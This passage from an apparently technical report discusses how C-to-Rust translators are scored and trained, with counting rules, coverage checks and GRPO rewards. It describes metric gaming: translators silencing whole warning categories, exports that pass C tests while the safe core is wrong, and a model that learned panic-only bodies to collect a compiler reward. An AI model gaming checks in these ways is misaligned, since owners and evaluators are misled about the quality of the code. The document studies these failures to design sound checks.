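This avoids the distortions in the invented example, as long as readers do not rank translators by the raw number alone. But someone has to read the code, which limits how many translations the evaluators can describe, so the method cannot work for a training process that scores thousands of translations.

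TRACTOR's guide for scoring style by hand penalises required unsafe code less than a count does. One of its six dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5, covers error handling and unsafe code. Level 1 covers unsafe code that lacks a safety comment or goes beyond what the FFI clearly needs. At level 3, unsafe blocks are narrow and each has a comment that justifies it. At level 5, unsafe code is either absent or documented well enough for an external audit. A library with 20 required unsafe operations can therefore get the top mark if they are documented that well. But the guide caps this score at 2 if Clippy finds a likely correctness error, and at 1 if the code has undefined behaviour.

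Okhravi and colleagues have also seen translators make an automatic count look better than it should. Rust lets developers silence a Clippy warning with an `allow` attribute, which is legitimate if a comment explains why. Some translators silenced whole categories of warnings across the entire project. The automatic style measure does not distinguish between these cases, so reviewers have to do so manually.

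### A safe function that nothing called

At least one TRACTOR team's translation, as mentioned earlier, contained an unsafe export that repeated the logic of a safe internal function instead of calling it. Okhravi and colleagues do not name the team or the function, but the byte buffer can illustrate the problem:

```rust
// in the safe core
pub fn count_lines(bytes: &[u8]) -> usize {
    0   // wrong, but nothing calls this function
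}

// in the exports
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_lines(b: *const CByteBuf) -> usize {
    let buf = unsafe { &*b };
    let (mut lines, mut i) = (0, 0);
    while i < buf.len {
        if unsafe { *buf.data.add(i) } == b'\n' { lines += 1; }
        i += 1;
    }
    lines
}
```

The exported `bytebuf_lines` returns the right number, so every C test passes. Because `count_lines` has no C symbol, the harness cannot call it, and the tests would still pass if the translator deleted it.

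The unsafe count also barely distinguishes this export, which contains three unsafe operations, from the proper shim shown earlier, which contains two. Under the safe-core rule, the translation gets full marks because `count_lines` is safe and the rule excludes the export.

The library's owner is worse off than the score suggests, because the passing tests ran only the unsafe code and never the safe function `count_lines`. Once all callers are in Rust and the owner removes the C exports, the program will start to use `count_lines`, and the line counts will be wrong.

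The compiler catches some of these cases, because it warns about unused functions that no other crate could call. If the core is in its own crate, `count_lines` has to be public so that the shims can call it, and the warning disappears. A translator can also switch the warning off, as C2Rust does in the files it generates.

### Checking that the exports use the core

An evaluator can measure which parts of the core run during the C tests. The Rust compiler can insert counters into the library, and a report after the test run shows how often each line ran. If the C tests call `bytebuf_lines` but the body of `count_lines` never runs, the export does not use `count_lines`.

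A sensible check compares how much of the core the tests reach with how much of the original C code they reach. The evaluator should not expect the tests to reach the entire core, because they may not reach all of the C code either. Intel had an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview write tests for the 68 libraries in TRACTOR's second battery. The agent's task was to reach every branch of the C code by calling only public functions, and it reached 88% on average. For the two libraries with the lowest coverage, Intel confirmed by hand that no call to a public function could reach more.

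Coverage shows that a function ran, but not that the export used its result. A shim could call `count_lines`, ignore the number and return one it computed itself. To detect this, the evaluator can deliberately break the core and see whether the C tests fail, as described earlier. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* used this idea to select functions for a dataset. It removed the body of one Rust function at a time, ran the project's tests, and counted the function as covered if a test failed.

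When checking a shim by replacing the body of the function it calls, the best replacement returns a plausible wrong value, such as a line count that is one too high. The replacement has to compile, since a build error would also make the tests fail. It should not panic, because a panic would stop the test even if the shim ignores the function's result.

Alternatively, the evaluator can write the shims and let the translator supply only the core. The translator then can't hide logic in the exports, and all translations contain the same unsafe operations outside the core, so their raw counts can be compared fairly. The evaluator must also define the safe Rust interface that the shims call. As with CRUST-Bench, this takes manual work and means the translator doesn't choose the types. Intel's system fixes only the signatures of its shims, so the model that writes the bodies could still put program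 logic there.

A second set of tests can call the safe interface directly. One test that passes "a\nb\n" to `count_lines` would expose the error, because the function would return 0 instead of 2. If the translator chose the interface, the evaluator doesn't know what to call. In that case, the translator could supply an adapter that reads a test vector and calls the core. The adapter would not need raw pointers, so the evaluator could forbid unsafe code there too. The adapter could still contain program logic, but that logic would be safe.

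*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a system called TRAIL, in which an agent writes tests for a fixed Rust interface. For each test, the agent writes a small C program, the function signatures that the Rust version must have, a harness that calls those functions, and assertions based on the C program's behaviour. TRAIL keeps a test only if the C program runs and the harness compiles against an empty implementation. TRAIL uses the tests to improve a set of written translation rules, but an evaluator could use the same format to test a library's core.

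### Rewards in reinforcement learning

A weak scoring rule does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training makes the model repeat whatever scored well. At least two groups have trained C-to-Rust translators by reinforcement learning, but neither describes tests through the C ABI or includes unsafe code in the reward. As of October 2026, no published translator appears to have been trained with a reward from a C-ABI harness.

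Luo and colleagues trained their system, TRAVEL, on 16,639 examples from a public collection of programming tasks. Half of the reward is the test-based part described earlier, for which a language model wrote five inputs per C function. The other half comes from a second model that scores the reasoning the translator wrote before the code. They trained that model on data from an earlier search, which recorded how often similar reasoning led to a correct translation.

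Luo and colleagues measured unsafe code only after training. On the public tasks, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced none either before or after reinforcement learning. They also tried 100 C functions from Huawei's products and 107 from the Linux kernel, which resemble the code in real libraries more closely. The table gives the share of translations that contained unsafe code:

| Model | C functions | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
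|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Huawei | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Linux | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Huawei | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Linux | 27% | 24% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Huawei | 7% | 3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Linux | 5% | 8% |

Luo and colleagues report that TRAVEL reduces this share by 13 percentage points on each set, but they compare it with the average of all other methods, most of which only prompt an untrained model. Reinforcement learning alone increased the share in three comparisons and decreased it in three, which is unsurprising because the reward does not depend on unsafe code. Some of the differences are only a few functions. These functions also had no tests, and about half or more of the translations did not compile.

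The other translator is DepTrans, from *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*. If *N* is the number of compiler errors, the reward for a single function is

*R* = 1 / (1 + *N*) + share of unit tests passed.

In 310 of the 2,680 training examples, the code came from larger projects and could not run on its own. For these examples, the second term was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference translation in wording and structure. This could affect unsafe code indirectly, because a model scores higher by imitating the reference whether or not the reference is safe.

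DepTrans also reports an experiment in which the reward consisted only of the compiler term, so the model could earn all of it without translating anything. Almost 98% of the resulting translations compiled, but none was correct, because the model had learned to write trivial function bodies such as a call to `panic!`. With both terms, 61% compiled and 44% were correct.

A penalty for unsafe code has the same weakness, because a function that only panics contains no unsafe operations. If the invented library's penalty were 0.05 per operation instead of 0.01, the complete translation with the safe core would score 0 under the raw count, the same as a library whose 12 functions all panic.

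Some related systems do not train on test results. Of these, the model in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* comes closest to being tested through the C interface. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained this 27-billion-parameter model on Rust code, debugging examples and pairs of C and Rust solutions to programming exercises. Only after training did they evaluate it with SACTOR, which links Rust functions into the original C program, and they report a success rate of 87.2%. The TRAIL and ACToR papers call their methods adversarial, but these methods improve written rules, tests and translations without changing the model.

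### How the counting rules would work as rewards

TRAVEL and DepTrans both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that changes what the counting rules do. The model writes several translations of the same C code, eight in TRAVEL's case. Each translation *k* with reward *r<sub>k</sub>* then receives an advantage:

*A<sub>k</sub>* = (*r<sub>k</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

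Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the same 20 operations from every translation's count raises each reward in the group, and therefore the mean, by 0.20, so no advantage changes. The safe core and the unsafe core, as a group of two, would get advantages of +1 and −1 with or without the subtraction. Penalizing required unsafe code is therefore harmless in GRPO if every translation in the group has the same amount of it.

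The raw count does harm when a translation can avoid the required operations by failing tests. Under this count, the complete translation scores 0.800 and the one with a missing function scores 0.807. In a group of these two, the difference of 0.007 becomes an advantage of +1 for leaving the function out and −1 for the complete library. With the reference count, the scores are 1.00 and 0.92, and the signs are reversed. This reversal depends on keeping the count from falling below zero, since subtracting 20 without this limit would again reward leaving the function out.

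The safe-core rule would also work as a reward, because the compiler can enforce it. It would need a check that the exports use the core, or the model could learn to write all the logic in the shims. Measuring coverage takes one test run per translation. Replacing each core function with a wrong version, to see whether the tests fail, takes more runs. With 12 core functions, assuming one per export, it takes 12 more builds and test runs per translation, or 96 for a group of eight. A trainer could measure coverage for every translation but replace only one or two randomly chosen functions in each, so that the model cannot predict which ones will be replaced.
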